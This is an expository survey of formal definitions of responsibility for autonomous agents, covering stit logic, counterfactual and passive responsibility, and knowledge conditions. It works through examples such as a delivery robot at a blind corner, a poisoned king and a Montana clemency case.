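# Formal Definitions of Responsibility, Indifference and Recklessness for Autonomous Agents

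## What a definition of responsibility has to specify

Responsibility is a relation between an agent and an outcome. People appeal to it when they blame a driver for a crash, put someone in charge of the catering, or ask who has to pay for the damage. Over the past few decades, logicians, computer scientists and philosophers have written exact definitions of it in terms of choices, causes and beliefs, partly so that the definitions can apply to machines that act on their own. No single definition has become standard. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) call responsibility a vague concept that allows many formal definitions, and they count at least four besides the most popular one.

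### The corner case

In a made-up example, a delivery robot comes to a blind corner, and with probability 0.1 a person is standing just around the corner. If the robot rushes round, it injures anyone who is there. If it looks first, it loses 1 unit of time and injures nobody. An injury counts as a loss of 100 units.

| | Robot rushes | Robot looks first |
|---|---|---|
| Person behind the corner (probability 0.1) | injury, loss 100 | no injury, loss 1 |
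| Nobody there (probability 0.9) | no injury, loss 0 | no injury, loss 1 |

Rushing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and looking has a certain loss of 1. Looking is therefore much better in expectation, and would remain better as long as the chance of a person being there was above 0.01. Still, nine times out of ten, the robot that rushes injures no one and saves a unit of time. The robot's estimate of the risk is also 0.1, except in variants that change it. The outcome at issue, written φ, is "someone was injured".

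### Four senses of "responsible"

If the robot rushes and hurts someone, the sentence "the robot was responsible" can mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of responsibility, building on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. An agent or thing is causally responsible if it is a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the main one. The robot is causally responsible in this sense, and the wall that hid the person might be too, since facts and events can also be causes. Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The robot has the task of delivering parcels, and the company that runs it may have a legal duty of care toward passers-by. Legal liability means being open to punishment or to a claim for compensation. In a negligence claim, for instance, the injured person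 must show that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury falls within the scope of the duty. Moral responsibility has two layers. An agent is the author of an outcome if it caused the outcome, could have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. It is open to blame if it also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another.

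In this scheme, someone must be a cause of an outcome to be liable or morally responsible for it, but being a cause is far from enough. Even the requirement to be a cause has exceptions. Porter and colleagues themselves mention employers who are held responsible for the wrongs of their employees, and Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, mentions the captain who is responsible for everything that happens on the ship.

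Porter and colleagues think an AI system can be responsible in only two of the four senses, because it can be a cause and can have tasks. No legal system treats it as a person, and they argue that it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose not to act as it does. Beckers counts any action that results from the correct operation of the program as under the system's control. He defines moral responsibility for such systems but leaves aside blame and praise, which he treats as stronger notions. Formal definitions will not settle this disagreement about what control is, because they start from a set of options open to the agent. It is therefore safer to read "the robot is responsible" as "the robot meets the listed conditions". This reading leaves open whether anyone may resent the robot, and at present no one may fine it.

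### Looking back and looking ahead

The word "responsibility" can also refer either to something that has already happened or to a duty to do something in the future. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, contrasts a judge who wants to find out who was responsible for a killing with a student who is responsible for handing in an essay.

Forward-looking responsibility includes anticipation as well as duty. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) studies an agent that works out, before it acts, whether a plan could make it responsible afterwards. The paper calls this anticipation, as opposed to attribution, which takes place once the facts are known. At the corner, a duty would be a rule such as "look before you turn". Attribution has to wait for an injury, but the robot can anticipate, while it is still choosing,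 that rushing could make it responsible for φ and looking could not. The difference matters most when the robot rushes and no injury occurs. There is then nothing to attribute, yet the robot exposed itself to responsibility exactly as much as if an injury had occurred. A log of attributions alone would therefore omit the nine rushes in ten that cause no injury.

Most of the formal work concerns backward-looking responsibility, and within it the causal sense. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, state that their subject is causal responsibility, which they regard as necessary for legal and moral responsibility. Parker and colleagues add a condition about what the agent knew, but stop short of moral responsibility because philosophers disagree so widely about its criteria. *Counterfactual Reasoning for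 Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also defines backward-looking responsibility, then applies it to forward-looking decisions in which players weigh their share of responsibility against their reward when choosing a strategy. The definitions by Beckers and by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, come closest to blame. They combine causes with the agent's own probabilities.

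### Why a machine needs the definition written down

Courts manage without much of this. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, recounts how British judges have declined to explain to juries what intent is; one of them, Lord Bridge, advised leaving it to "the jury's good sense". Ashton doubts that good sense will be enough for algorithms. People judge other people competently because they share a great deal of experience and can assume that a defendant knows what everyone knows. An algorithm can have any design, so there may be no common knowledge to assume. The trial judge in the case that Lord Bridge decided had told the jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look in. An engineer can inspect a program, but needs a definition to know what to look for, and the program has to contain the thing defined. Ashton points out that some learning systems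 never explicitly predict the results of their actions, so a robot of that kind might not contain the 0.1 at all.

A second group of reasons concerns machines that would use the definition themselves. Beckers wants a definition that an AI system can apply in its own decisions, which means stating it in a language that a programmer can implement. De Giacomo and colleagues write that a system can repair damage it determines it is responsible for, and can avoid an act if it foresees being responsible for the result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner likewise expect that autonomous agents will need some way to evaluate moral responsibility.

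Autonomous systems could also strain legal institutions. In *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems*, Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2022) argue that a society that automates its transport will need far more judges if every incident goes to court. They propose formal tools to support courts, not replace them, and add that an exact definition would tell manufacturers which events a vehicle has to record. The REINS project (2014), an early attempt to automate such checks, arose from a concern that people who delegate to machines may lose track of their own liabilities. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law article, attributes the problem to legal doctrine, describing rules about the guilty mind as built around human beings. It proposes observable substitutes, such as a system's goal-directedness in place of intent.

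The argument from planning is stronger than the argument from workload. A legislature could relieve the courts by making operators strictly liable, with no inquiry into the machine's beliefs or aims, so the workload argument does not by itself require a definition of responsibility for machines. But a robot that is planning has to choose before anyone has been hurt, so it cannot rely on a jury's good sense.

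### The conditions a definition can contain

Nearly all the definitions take their conditions from the same set of six, but they differ in which ones they include and how they define them.

| Condition | At the corner, after a rush that injures someone |
|---|---|
| The outcome occurred | Met: φ is true |
| The agent contributed to it | Met: the rush injured the person |
| The agent could have done otherwise | Met: it could have looked |
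| The agent knew | Partly: it knew of a 0.1 risk, but not that anyone was there |
| The agent intended the outcome | Open: depends on the robot's aims |
| The agent broke a norm | Open: depends on whether a rule required it to look |

Under Beckers's schema, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed that some other action would have let it avoid being responsible. As Beckers acknowledges, the last condition makes the definition circular. One has to replace it with something more definite, such as the belief that the other action would not have led to the outcome, or the weaker belief that it would not have caused it. Ramírez Abarca instead defines three kinds of responsibility with increasingly strict conditions. Causal responsibility requires only that the agent was the material author of the outcome, informational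 responsibility requires that it also acted knowingly, and motivational responsibility requires both knowledge and intention. Whether the agent deserves blame or praise then depends on what it ought to have done. The robot at the corner is causally responsible. Whether it is also informationally responsible depends on whether running a known risk of one in ten counts as acting knowingly, and cases like this account for much of the difficulty of defining recklessness.

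An agent may contribute to an outcome by bringing it about, letting it happen, or belonging to a group that brings it about, and Parker and colleagues define each separately. "Could have done otherwise" also has more than one meaning. According to Mohsen and Naumov, the literature has taken it to mean that the agent had a strategy that avoids the harm no matter what the others do. De Giacomo and colleagues require only that some other strategy would have prevented the outcome, given what the environment actually did. The two readings agree in the corner example, because looking avoids the harm whether or not anyone is there. They differ when safety depends on somebody else's cooperation. Harry Frankfurt, whose 1969 wording of the principle the formal papers quote, constructed examples in which an agent seems responsible although it could not have done otherwise, so even including the condition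 needs defending.

Even the first row of the table is optional. Ashton's definition of intent omits it, because an assassin who takes a long shot intends the death whether or not the bullet hits. Under that definition, a robot could intend to injure someone at a corner even if nobody was standing there.

### Three ways to write the case down

To check any of these conditions one needs a description of the situation that a computer could work with. Three kinds are common.

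A game tree shows who chooses what, and in which order. In Mohsen and Naumov's version, arrows join the nodes, and some end points count as harmful. Each decision node belongs to an agent or to nobody, in which case we can think of nature as choosing. A strategy picks one outgoing arrow at every node that belongs to the agent. At the corner, nature moves first, to node n₁ (a person is there) or node n₂ (nobody is). Both nodes belong to the robot, and each has an arrow for rushing and an arrow for looking. That makes four end points, one for each cell of the corner table, and only "person, rush" is harmful. Mohsen and Naumov define an agent as responsible for a harm if, somewhere along the path that led to it, the agent had a strategy that would have avoided harm. The robot that rushed into someone is therefore responsible, because it could have looked. The bare tree doesn't include the 0.1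 probability, so the verdict would be the same at one in a million. Stit logic, which has operators for what an agent's choice guarantees, uses similar branching structures.

A causal model consists of variables and equations. Some variables get their values from outside the model, such as whatever brought a person to the corner that day, and the equations determine the rest. Let P = 1 if a person is there, A = 1 if the robot rushes and A = 0 if it looks, I = 1 if there is an injury, and T be the time lost. Two equations describe the corner:

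I = A × P

T = 1 − A

With P = 1 and A = 1, the equations give I = 1. To find out what would have happened if the robot had looked, one sets A to 0 by hand, leaves P alone, and solves again, which gives I = 0 and T = 1. Setting a variable by hand is called an intervention, and the notation [A ← 0](I = 0) means that there would have been no injury if the robot had looked. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent the agent's uncertainty as a probability distribution over such models and their outside conditions. The robot assigns probability 0.1 to P = 1 and 0.9 to P = 0, so it expects an injury with probability 0.1 if it rushes and 0 if it looks. Their framework also assigns a utility to each complete outcome, which here is −(100 × I + T).

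Causal models can also have intermediate steps, such as a brake that fails because a sensor was dirty. Beckers criticizes Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees's influential game-theoretic account because the agents' strategies in it determine the outcome directly. He concedes that games in tree form might do better.

The knowledge operator K represents what the agent knows. The formula K_r φ means that φ holds in every situation that the robot r cannot tell apart from the actual one. As the robot approaches the corner, there are two such situations, one with a person and one without. Assume that the robot knows which action it is taking. If it rushes and someone is there, φ is true but K_r φ is false, because the same rush hurts nobody in the situation without a person. K_r ¬φ is also false, so the robot does not know that the rush is safe. If it looks, K_r ¬φ is true, since nobody gets hurt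 in either situation. Parker and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an autonomous vehicle at a junction knows that another vehicle is near but not whether it has already crossed. Like the bare tree, K takes no account of probability, so the robot does not know that the rush is safe whether the risk is 0.1 or 0.0001.

K also rules out strategies that the tree contains but the robot cannot carry out. The robot has two nodes and two options at each, hence four strategies. The best is to look if a person is there and rush if not, with an expected loss of 0.1, but the robot cannot follow it because it cannot tell n₁ from n₂ when it chooses. It can follow only the two strategies that prescribe the same action at both nodes, always rush and always look. Excluding the others does not change the verdict here, since always looking also avoids harm. But if the robot could not look and had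 to choose between two corridors with a person hidden in one of them, the tree would still contain a strategy that avoids the harm, which is to take the empty corridor. A definition without K would hold the robot responsible for failing to follow it.

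## Making an outcome happen

The most direct ground for holding an agent responsible is that it made the outcome happen. "Seeing to it that" logic, or stit logic, formalizes this idea. An agent sees to an outcome when its choice leaves no way for the outcome to fail. The logic does not describe the movements or mechanisms involved. The philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced the form "a sees to it that φ" in 1988. Brian Chellas had proposed a similar operator some twenty years earlier, and *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency* (Chellas 1992) compares the two.

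### Moments, histories and choices

Stit logic represents time as a tree of moments, each with a single past and possibly many futures. A history is a complete path through the tree and represents one full way the world could go. Several histories can pass through the same moment, so a formula is true or false at a pair m/h, where m is a moment and h is a history through m. If φ is true on every history through m, then φ is settled at m, written □φ. If φ is true on at least one such history, then φ is possible at m, written ◇φ.

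An agent's options at a moment divide the histories through it into groups that do not overlap. Each group is one choice, and contains every way the world might go on if the agent makes that choice. A choice rules out the other groups but usually leaves more than one history open, because other agents and nature also affect what happens. The definition is then short:

[a stit]φ is true at m/h if and only if φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in the choice that a makes at m/h.

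Choices made at the same moment must also be independent, meaning that every combination of them must be possible. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) calls this a pivotal principle of stit. Belnap and Perloff (1993), in *In the realm of agents*, discuss an apparent counterexample. Porthos can spend a few coins on a debt, and Athos can spend the same coins on dinner, but the coins can't go to both. They reply that if Porthos really can guarantee at this moment that the coins go to the debt, then Athos cannot guarantee the dinner, because he needs Porthos to hold back. "Can" here means "can, whatever anyone else does", which is much stronger than its usual meaning.

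### Why nobody sees to the sunrise

As it stands, the definition makes the robot responsible for tomorrow's sunrise. The sun rises on every history through the present moment, so it rises on every history in whichever choice the robot makes. The deliberative stit, which Horty and Belnap (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, studied at length, adds a second clause:

[a dstit]φ = [a stit]φ ∧ ◇¬φ

The new clause requires some history through the same moment on which φ is false. The sun rises on every history, so nobody sees to it that the sun rises. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *Logics of Responsibility*, traces the word "deliberative" to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate only about what could be otherwise. The word is a little misleading because, as Ramírez Abarca points out, an unconscious or unintended choice can satisfy the definition.

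The second clause requires only that φ could have been false. The definition of active responsibility in Ramírez Abarca's shorter paper also requires that the agent could have guaranteed that φ was false: [a stit]φ ∧ ◇[a stit]¬φ. An example in the thesis, adapted from *The Brothers Karamazov*, shows the difference. Mitya can break into his father Fyodor's bedroom or leave. At the same moment, the servant Smerdyakov can trick Fyodor into unlocking the door, or leave. Fyodor gets badly hurt unless both men leave. Mitya leaves and Smerdyakov plays his trick. Smerdyakov's choice guaranteed the injury, and the injury was not settled, so he deliberatively saw to it. But he was not actively responsible for it under the stricter definition, because Mitya might have broken in, so Smerdyakov could not have guaranteed Fyodor's safety.

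Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that conditions of this kind are lenient on blameworthy agents, but adopts them because they simplify the relation between active and passive responsibility. That simplification does not seem to justify the leniency. Smerdyakov did the harm, and he should not escape responsibility because someone else might have done it. Active responsibility is better understood as the deliberative stit.

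### The corner with a person there

Suppose a person is behind the corner, so the robot is at node n₁. Two histories pass through n₁. On h₁ the robot rushes and injures the person, and on h₂ it looks and injures nobody. Each of the robot's choices contains exactly one of these histories. If the robot rushes, φ is true on every history in its choice, so [r stit]φ holds. φ is false on h₂, so the injury was not settled and [r dstit]φ also holds, which makes the robot actively responsible.

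The robot does not know that it is making φ happen, because it cannot tell n₁ from n₂, where the same rush hurts nobody. K_r[r stit]φ is therefore false. Ramírez Abarca's condition for the knowing form of active responsibility is K_a[a stit]φ ∧ ◇K_a[a stit]¬φ. The robot fails the first half of this condition. It meets the second half, because it could have looked instead, knowing that looking was safe.

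The robot does knowingly guarantee a conditional. Let P be "a person is there". Rushing makes "if P, then φ" true at both nodes, so K_r[r stit](P → φ) holds. The robot knows that rushing injures anyone who is there, but it doesn't know whether anyone is there.

### Responsibility as a basic operator

Stit logic defines responsibility in terms of choices, whereas *A Logic of Delegation* (Norman and Reed, 2009) takes responsibility as basic and gives rules for reasoning with it. In its notation, S_x A means that x is responsible for achieving the state of affairs A, and T_x α means that x is responsible for the action α being carried out, whether by x or by someone else. αˣ means that x itself performs α. This gives six kinds of responsibility, three positive and three negative.

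| Responsible for | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| One's own action | performance, T_x αˣ: the robot's own rushing | forbearance, T_x ¬αˣ: the robot's not rushing |
| An action by anyone | assurance, T_x α: some robot's rushing | interdiction, T_x ¬α: no robot's rushing |
| A state | establishment, S_x A: someone's injury | prohibition, S_x ¬A: nobody's injury |

The separation matters most when one agent acts through another. Suppose a dispatcher d is responsible for the robot r being responsible for the injury φ, written S_d S_r φ. One of Norman and Reed's axioms then implies S_d φ, so the dispatcher is also responsible for the injury. They take the axiom from Chellas, who based it on the legal maxim that he who acts through another acts himself.

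Belnap and Perloff prove that in stit logic one agent can never see to it that a different agent sees to something. The argument is easiest to follow with the deliberative stit and simultaneous choices. If the robot deliberatively sees to φ, then φ is false on some other history through that moment. That history belongs to a different choice available to the robot, which does not guarantee φ. Because the agents' choices are independent, the robot could make that other choice whatever the dispatcher chooses, so the dispatcher has not guaranteed that the robot sees to φ.

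Belnap and Perloff grant that people often speak of one agent making another act, and they offer substitutes for such claims. Someone who gives an order sees to it that another agent has an obligation. Someone who makes a threat may see to it that the other agent does one of two things. Someone may also make it highly probable that another agent will act. A robot that always obeys, however, has no real choice at the corner, so the dispatcher's order can itself guarantee the injury, and the dispatcher alone sees to it that the injury occurs.

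Norman and Reed can also distinguish responsibility for a possibility from possible responsibility. In their example, a consultant releases a psychiatric patient, who goes home and murders his family. One might conclude that the consultant is responsible for the possibility of the murder or, more strongly, that the consultant could become responsible for the murder itself. Norman and Reed think that legal systems generally do not accept the stronger inference. They suggest that the weaker conclusion would fit a charge of negligence but not one of murder.

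Norman and Reed's logic does not link actions to their consequences. If the robot rushes, a default rule makes it responsible for rushing, with exceptions for cases such as diminished responsibility, but no rule makes it responsible for the injury. Norman and Reed deliberately leave the link from action to injury to a separate reasoning component with its own model of causality. In the corner example, then, their logic can pass responsibility for the injury up the chain of command only after something else has established it. Stit logic can establish it, but has no names for actions, so it cannot distinguish rushing from any other choice with the same results.

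Norman and Reed's axioms and the deliberative stit also treat inevitable outcomes differently. Norman and Reed leave out the rule that would make every agent responsible for every logical truth. However, their axioms let one replace A with an equivalent statement, such as "A, and it either rains or it doesn't", and then split the conjunction. An agent responsible for anything is therefore responsible for its either raining or not. The sunrise is not a logical truth, so the axioms neither make anyone responsible for it nor rule that out. Under the deliberative stit, no agent is responsible for the sunrise or for any logical truth.

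### Outcomes that depend on luck

An assassin fires from a distance at which one shot in ten would hit, and the victim dies. If the bullet's path was not yet settled when the assassin fired, the choice to fire also includes histories in which the bullet misses. The assassin therefore did not see to the death, but few people would conclude that the assassin was not responsible for it.

The corner case has the same weakness if the timing changes. Suppose the person is not already behind the corner but may step out, with probability 0.1, at the moment the robot chooses. The choice to rush now contains one history with an injury and one without, so the robot sees to neither φ nor ¬φ, even if the person steps out and is hurt. The robot has the same information, runs the same risk and injures the same person as before, but it is actively responsible only in the original version. The two versions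 differ only in whether the person's position is fixed just before the choice or at the moment of choice.

In *A stit Logic Analysis of Morally Lucky and Legally Lucky Action Outcomes*, Broersen (2014) considers two men who each drink ten beers and drive home carefully. The police stop one and fine him 300 euros, while the other hits and kills someone crossing the road and is convicted of involuntary manslaughter. Broersen argues that their moral responsibility is the same, because they exercised the same agency up to that point. To express what they share, he replaces the guarantee of an outcome with a chance of it. His operator [a xstit≥c]φ means that a makes a choice which, by a's own beliefs about what the others are doing, has at least a chance c of bringing about φ. With c = 1 it reduces to a guarantee. When the person may step out at the last moment, a robot that rushes satisfies the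 formula for c = 0.1 whether or not anyone gets hurt.

Belnap and Perloff had advised against building probability into stit because they thought it makes problems harder to analyze. They preferred to keep the guarantee and put the probability into the outcome, as in "Kitty sees to it that a seduction is highly probable". Either way, the formula describes the risk the agent took and no longer requires the harm to have occurred. Broersen also defines an attempt at φ as a choice with the highest available chance of φ when some alternative has a lower one. This definition counts the assassin's act as an attempt. But because rushing carries a 0.1 risk of injury and looking carries none, it also counts the robot's rush as an attempt to injure someone, even though the robot rushed only to save time.

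### Outcomes that need two agents

Now suppose two robots rush at a person from opposite sides. The person can dodge one robot but not both, and is injured. The first robot's choice to rush contains a history in which the second holds back and nobody gets hurt, so the first robot did not see to the injury. By the same reasoning, neither did the second. Yet the injury was entirely their doing, and either robot could have prevented it by looking.

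Active responsibility is therefore a strict notion that does not cover harm several agents produce together or harm an agent merely risks. Belnap and Perloff say that we seldom guarantee the outcomes we talk about, so they regard stit as only an approximation to "sees to it that".

A group can also be an agent, which accounts for joint harm. A group's choice consists of the histories that all its members' choices have in common. Every history that the two robots' choices share contains an injury, so the pair sees to the injury. This definition is too broad, because the pair plus a third robot that was charging in the depot also sees to the injury. Belnap and Perloff therefore define a strict version, which also requires that no smaller group within the group sees to the outcome. This makes the pair responsible but not the trio.

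This correctly identifies who made the outcome happen, but it leaves open what each robot is individually responsible for. The two might belong to rival companies and know nothing of each other, and Broersen doubts that moral responsibility carries over to groups. Norman and Reed's group operators do define responsibility for individual members. If Alice and John have to get a presentation ready, each is responsible for at least one of them doing it. But these operators describe the assignment of a task, and the two robots never had a task in common.

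The reply works less well for risky harm. When the person steps out just as the robot rushes, the smallest group that guarantees the injury is the robot and the person it injures, and the strict version counts both as essential. If the injury depends instead on whether a brake happens to fail, the group must include nature, which cannot be responsible for anything.

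## Having been able to prevent it

When two robots rush at a person from opposite sides, neither sees to the injury, but either could have prevented it by looking. The ability to prevent harm is a separate ground for responsibility, and it covers harm that an agent merely lets happen. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) calls this "counterfactual responsibility".

### The three clauses

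Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, define the notion for groups, and a single agent counts as a group of one. A group is counterfactually responsible for φ if it meets three clauses:

- Occurrence: φ happened.
- Ability: at some point on the way to φ, the group had a strategy that would have prevented φ whatever the others did.
- Minimality: no smaller group within it had such a strategy at any point.

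In their example, four community leaders, N, E, W and S, visit a king. N carries a pill with 1 gram of poison, and E one with 3 grams. W and S carry pills with 3 and 5 grams of antidote. One gram of antidote cancels one gram of poison, but 4 grams of either substance left over in the wine will kill. N and E get access to the king's cup first, then W and S, and none of them knows what the others do. All four drop in their pills. The cup then holds 4 grams of poison and 8 of antidote, so 4 grams of antidote are left over and the king dies.

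No leader could have saved the king alone, but four groups could have:

| Group | What it could have done | Worst that could be left in the cup |
|---|---|---|
| N and S | Both keep their pills | 3 g of poison or 3 g of antidote |
| E and S | Both keep their pills | 1 g of poison or 3 g of antidote |
| W and S | W drops the pill, S keeps it | 1 g of poison, once N and E have dropped theirs |
| N, E and W | E drops the pill, N and W keep theirs | 3 g of poison or 2 g of antidote |

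N, W and S could also have saved the king together, but W and S did not need N, so the minimality clause excludes the three as a group. Without the clause, any group containing W and S would be responsible, such as W, S and the king's cook, or even the entire court.

*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) deliberately omits minimality because people blame groups loosely. For example, a headline that blames millennials for the decline of American cheese does not imply that no millennial likes it. This reasoning is fair for headlines, but anyone who wants to impose consequences on members for their group's responsibility needs the minimality clause.

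Because of minimality, the result for the two robots is also the opposite of the one under active responsibility. Each could have prevented the injury by itself, so each is responsible as a group of one, and the pair is not a responsible group.

### Knowing how to prevent it

Suppose a patient urgently needs a drug from a locked safe, and a robot has time to try one three-digit code. It enters 416, the right code is 417, and the patient dies. The game tree contains a strategy that would have saved the patient, namely entering 417. But the robot had no way of knowing that this was the strategy to follow. There were 1,000 situations it could not tell apart, one for each code. Two statements about them are easy to confuse:

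- For every situation, there is an entry that opens the safe.
- There is an entry that opens the safe in every situation.

The robot knows that the first statement is true, so it knows that a preventing strategy exists. It would know how to open the safe only if the second statement were true as well.

Naumov and Tao build this stronger requirement into their definition. A group C is blamable for φ, written B_C φ, if φ is true and C had a combination of actions that would have prevented φ in every starting situation that C could not distinguish from the actual one. In their example, a self-driving truck with failed brakes approaches an intersection. The driver of a car does not know the truck's speed, so she cannot tell whether slowing down or accelerating would avoid a collision. She slows down and they collide, although accelerating would have worked. She is not blamable, but a self-driving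 car that had received the truck's exact speed by radio would be. The agent must have known how to prevent φ but need not know that φ happened, so a murderer who never learns that the victim died is still to blame.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues also want to take knowledge into account, so they require the strategy to be uniform, meaning that each agent does the same thing in all situations that look the same to it. This requirement is too weak, because "Enter 417, whatever the code is" is a uniform strategy and opens the safe from the actual situation, the only one their definition tests. The robot that entered 416 would therefore count as having been able to save the patient. This conflicts with their informal statement that the group must have been able to preclude the outcome given its knowledge. Testing the strategy from every situation the group cannot tell apart from the actual one, as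 Naumov and Tao do, fixes the problem. The verdict on W and S does not change, because 3 grams of antidote are harmless whether the cup already holds 0, 1, 3 or 4 grams of poison.

Naumov and Tao's definition has another problem when applied to groups, because it pools what the members know. If one robot knows the first digit of the code and another knows the last two, they know the whole code between them. The definition then makes the pair blamable for not opening the safe, even if the robots couldn't communicate. It would be more reasonable to credit a group with a strategy only if its members could have combined their knowledge in time.

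Ignorance does not always excuse an agent under the corrected clause. If the robot could have phoned someone for the code, the plan "phone, and enter the code you hear" works in all 1,000 situations, so the robot knew how to open the safe. Naumov and Tao's games last a single move, so they cannot represent this plan, but a game with several steps can.

Sometimes those who could have prevented an outcome did not know how, but another party did. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (2019) discusses the death of a woman named Tatiana, whose parents had a strategy that would have saved her but did not know what it was, while the university did. In the paper's notation, B_C^D φ means that φ is true and group C knew how group D could have prevented it. If the robot picks the wrong one of two corridors, a camera system that could see the person hidden there has this kind of responsibility.

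### The corner, with and without a person

If the robot rushes when a person is behind the corner, φ occurs. Looking would have prevented it both at n₁, where the person is present, and at n₂, where nobody is, so the robot knew how to prevent the injury even though it did not know there was an injury to prevent. Minimality holds trivially because the only smaller group is the empty one. The robot is therefore counterfactually responsible.

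This verdict, unlike the one for active responsibility, does not depend on timing, because looking prevents the injury even if the person steps out at the same moment that the robot chooses.

If nobody is behind the corner, φ is false and the robot is not responsible for it, although it made the same choice on the same information. Responsibility therefore still depends partly on luck, but not on the size of the risk. Versions of the definition that measure risk have to add probabilities.

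The definition also covers more agents than one might like. If the injured person knew they could stay at home, they had a known strategy that would have prevented the injury. So did the company that could have kept the robot in its depot. The person, the company and the robot are each counterfactually responsible as groups of one. To single out the robot, one has to add what each of them ought to have done, or how burdensome it would have been for them to do it.

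### Who moves last

Whether an agent could have prevented an outcome can depend on the order in which agents act. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2024) illustrates this with a real case. In 1984, Barry Beach began a sentence of 100 years without parole in Montana for killing 17-year-old Kim Nees. In 2014, his attorney asked for clemency. A state Board could either deny the request, with no further review, or recommend clemency to the Governor, who could then grant or refuse it.

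To find out who could have ensured Beach's release, we work backward through the tree for one agent at a time. We first mark the end points where Beach goes free. We then mark each of that agent's nodes if at least one arrow from it leads to a marked node, and each node belonging to anyone else only if all its arrows do. The agent had a preventing strategy wherever the actual path passes through a marked node. When we test the Governor, we mark the Governor's node, because granting clemency leads to release, but not the Board's node, because the Board can deny the request. When we test the Board, we mark neither node, because the Governor might refuse.

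Shi then switches the order, so that the Governor decides first and the Board can act only if the Governor is in favor. The table shows the same test applied to both orders.

| What happens | Counterfactually responsible if the Board goes first | Counterfactually responsible if the Governor goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Both support clemency and Beach goes free | Both | Both |
| The Governor refuses and Beach stays in prison | The Governor | Nobody |
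| The Board denies clemency and Beach stays in prison | Nobody | The Board |

Whichever agent decides first, Beach is released only if both agents agree. An agent whose refusal keeps Beach in prison is counterfactually responsible only if it decides second, after the other has agreed. Agreeing first would not have guaranteed the release, because the other agent could still have refused.

Shi solves this by also using active responsibility. A Board that denies clemency at the first step guarantees that Beach stays in prison, so it is actively responsible for that outcome. Shi proves that in such games neither kind of responsibility can be defined in terms of the other. With two agents, someone is responsible in at least one of the two ways for any outcome that was not inevitable.

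This does not extend to three agents, as the rest of the story shows. The Board had made clear that it would deny the request, but the Governor supported Beach. In December 2014, the Montana legislature was considering a bill to let the Governor grant clemency without the Board's support. If the legislature had rejected the bill and the Board had then denied clemency, nobody would have been responsible for Beach's imprisonment in either way, which is called a responsibility gap. The House approved the bill in January 2015, and the Governor granted clemency that November. The Governor could have refused clemency, and so was counterfactually responsible for Beach's release.

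### Letting it happen, with and without an excuse

We can also reach a verdict on the Board by dropping the words "whatever the others did". Parker and colleagues call an agent passively responsible for φ if φ occurred and the agent could have avoided it by acting differently while everyone else's actions stayed the same. In their junction example, two vehicles move at the same time and collide. Each is passively responsible because it could have avoided the collision by waiting one step. Since the other could have done the same, neither is actively responsible.

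When agents follow strategies instead of fixed plans, it is less clear what to hold fixed. If the Board denies clemency, the record does not show what the Governor would have done with a recommendation. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore hold an agent passively responsible, based on a record, if at least one environment strategy fits the record and would have let the agent avoid φ. For the Board, the environment is the Governor. A strategy of granting clemency when the Board recommends it fits the record, so the Board is passively responsible for Beach's imprisonment.

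Passive responsibility is too easy to incur, though. The robot at the safe is passively responsible for the patient's death because, with the correct code held fixed, a different entry would have opened the safe. De Giacomo and colleagues deal with such cases by comparing strategies. One strategy dominates another for avoiding φ if it avoids φ under every behavior of the environment where the other does. An agent is inexcusably passively responsible if φ occurred and a strategy that dominates the one it used would have avoided φ. Not knowing what the environment would do is then no excuse, because the dominating strategy was at least as safe in every case. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2025) keeps the idea but calls it strong passive responsibility.

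Four cases show how the definitions differ. In the last one, a person is in the robot's way on a floor that may be oily. Braking works if the floor is dry and fails if it is oily. The robot does not brake, the floor turns out to be dry, and the robot injures the person.

| Case | Had a known preventing strategy | Passively responsible | Inexcusably so |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot rushes and injures someone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
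| The robot enters the wrong code | No | Yes | No |
| The Board denies clemency | No | Yes | Yes |
| The robot does not brake | No | Yes | Yes |

The inexcusable version gives the most plausible verdict in all four cases. No entry at the keypad dominates another, so the wrong guess is excusable. Recommending clemency dominates denying it as a way of getting Beach out, and braking dominates not braking. A robot that fails to brake should not escape responsibility just because the brakes might not have worked.

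However, dominance here depends only on avoiding φ. Staying in the depot would dominate almost any delivery route with even a small risk of injury, so an agent that followed the definition strictly would be over-cautious.

### Anticipation and its cost

An agent anticipates a kind of responsibility if it would incur that responsibility in some situation it considers possible, given some behavior of the other agents. Parker and colleagues prove that if every agent chooses a plan with which it does not anticipate passive responsibility for a given harm, the harm does not occur unless it was inevitable. The agents need not communicate, but such plans may not exist. De Giacomo and colleagues show that an agent avoids anticipating passive responsibility for φ only by using a strategy that dominates every other one for avoiding φ, and that such strategies are rare. In their example, a robot must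 ensure that a plant gets water exactly once, and it may rain. Watering in the morning fails if it rains in the evening, and not watering fails if it stays dry, so the robot anticipates passive responsibility for failure whichever it chooses.

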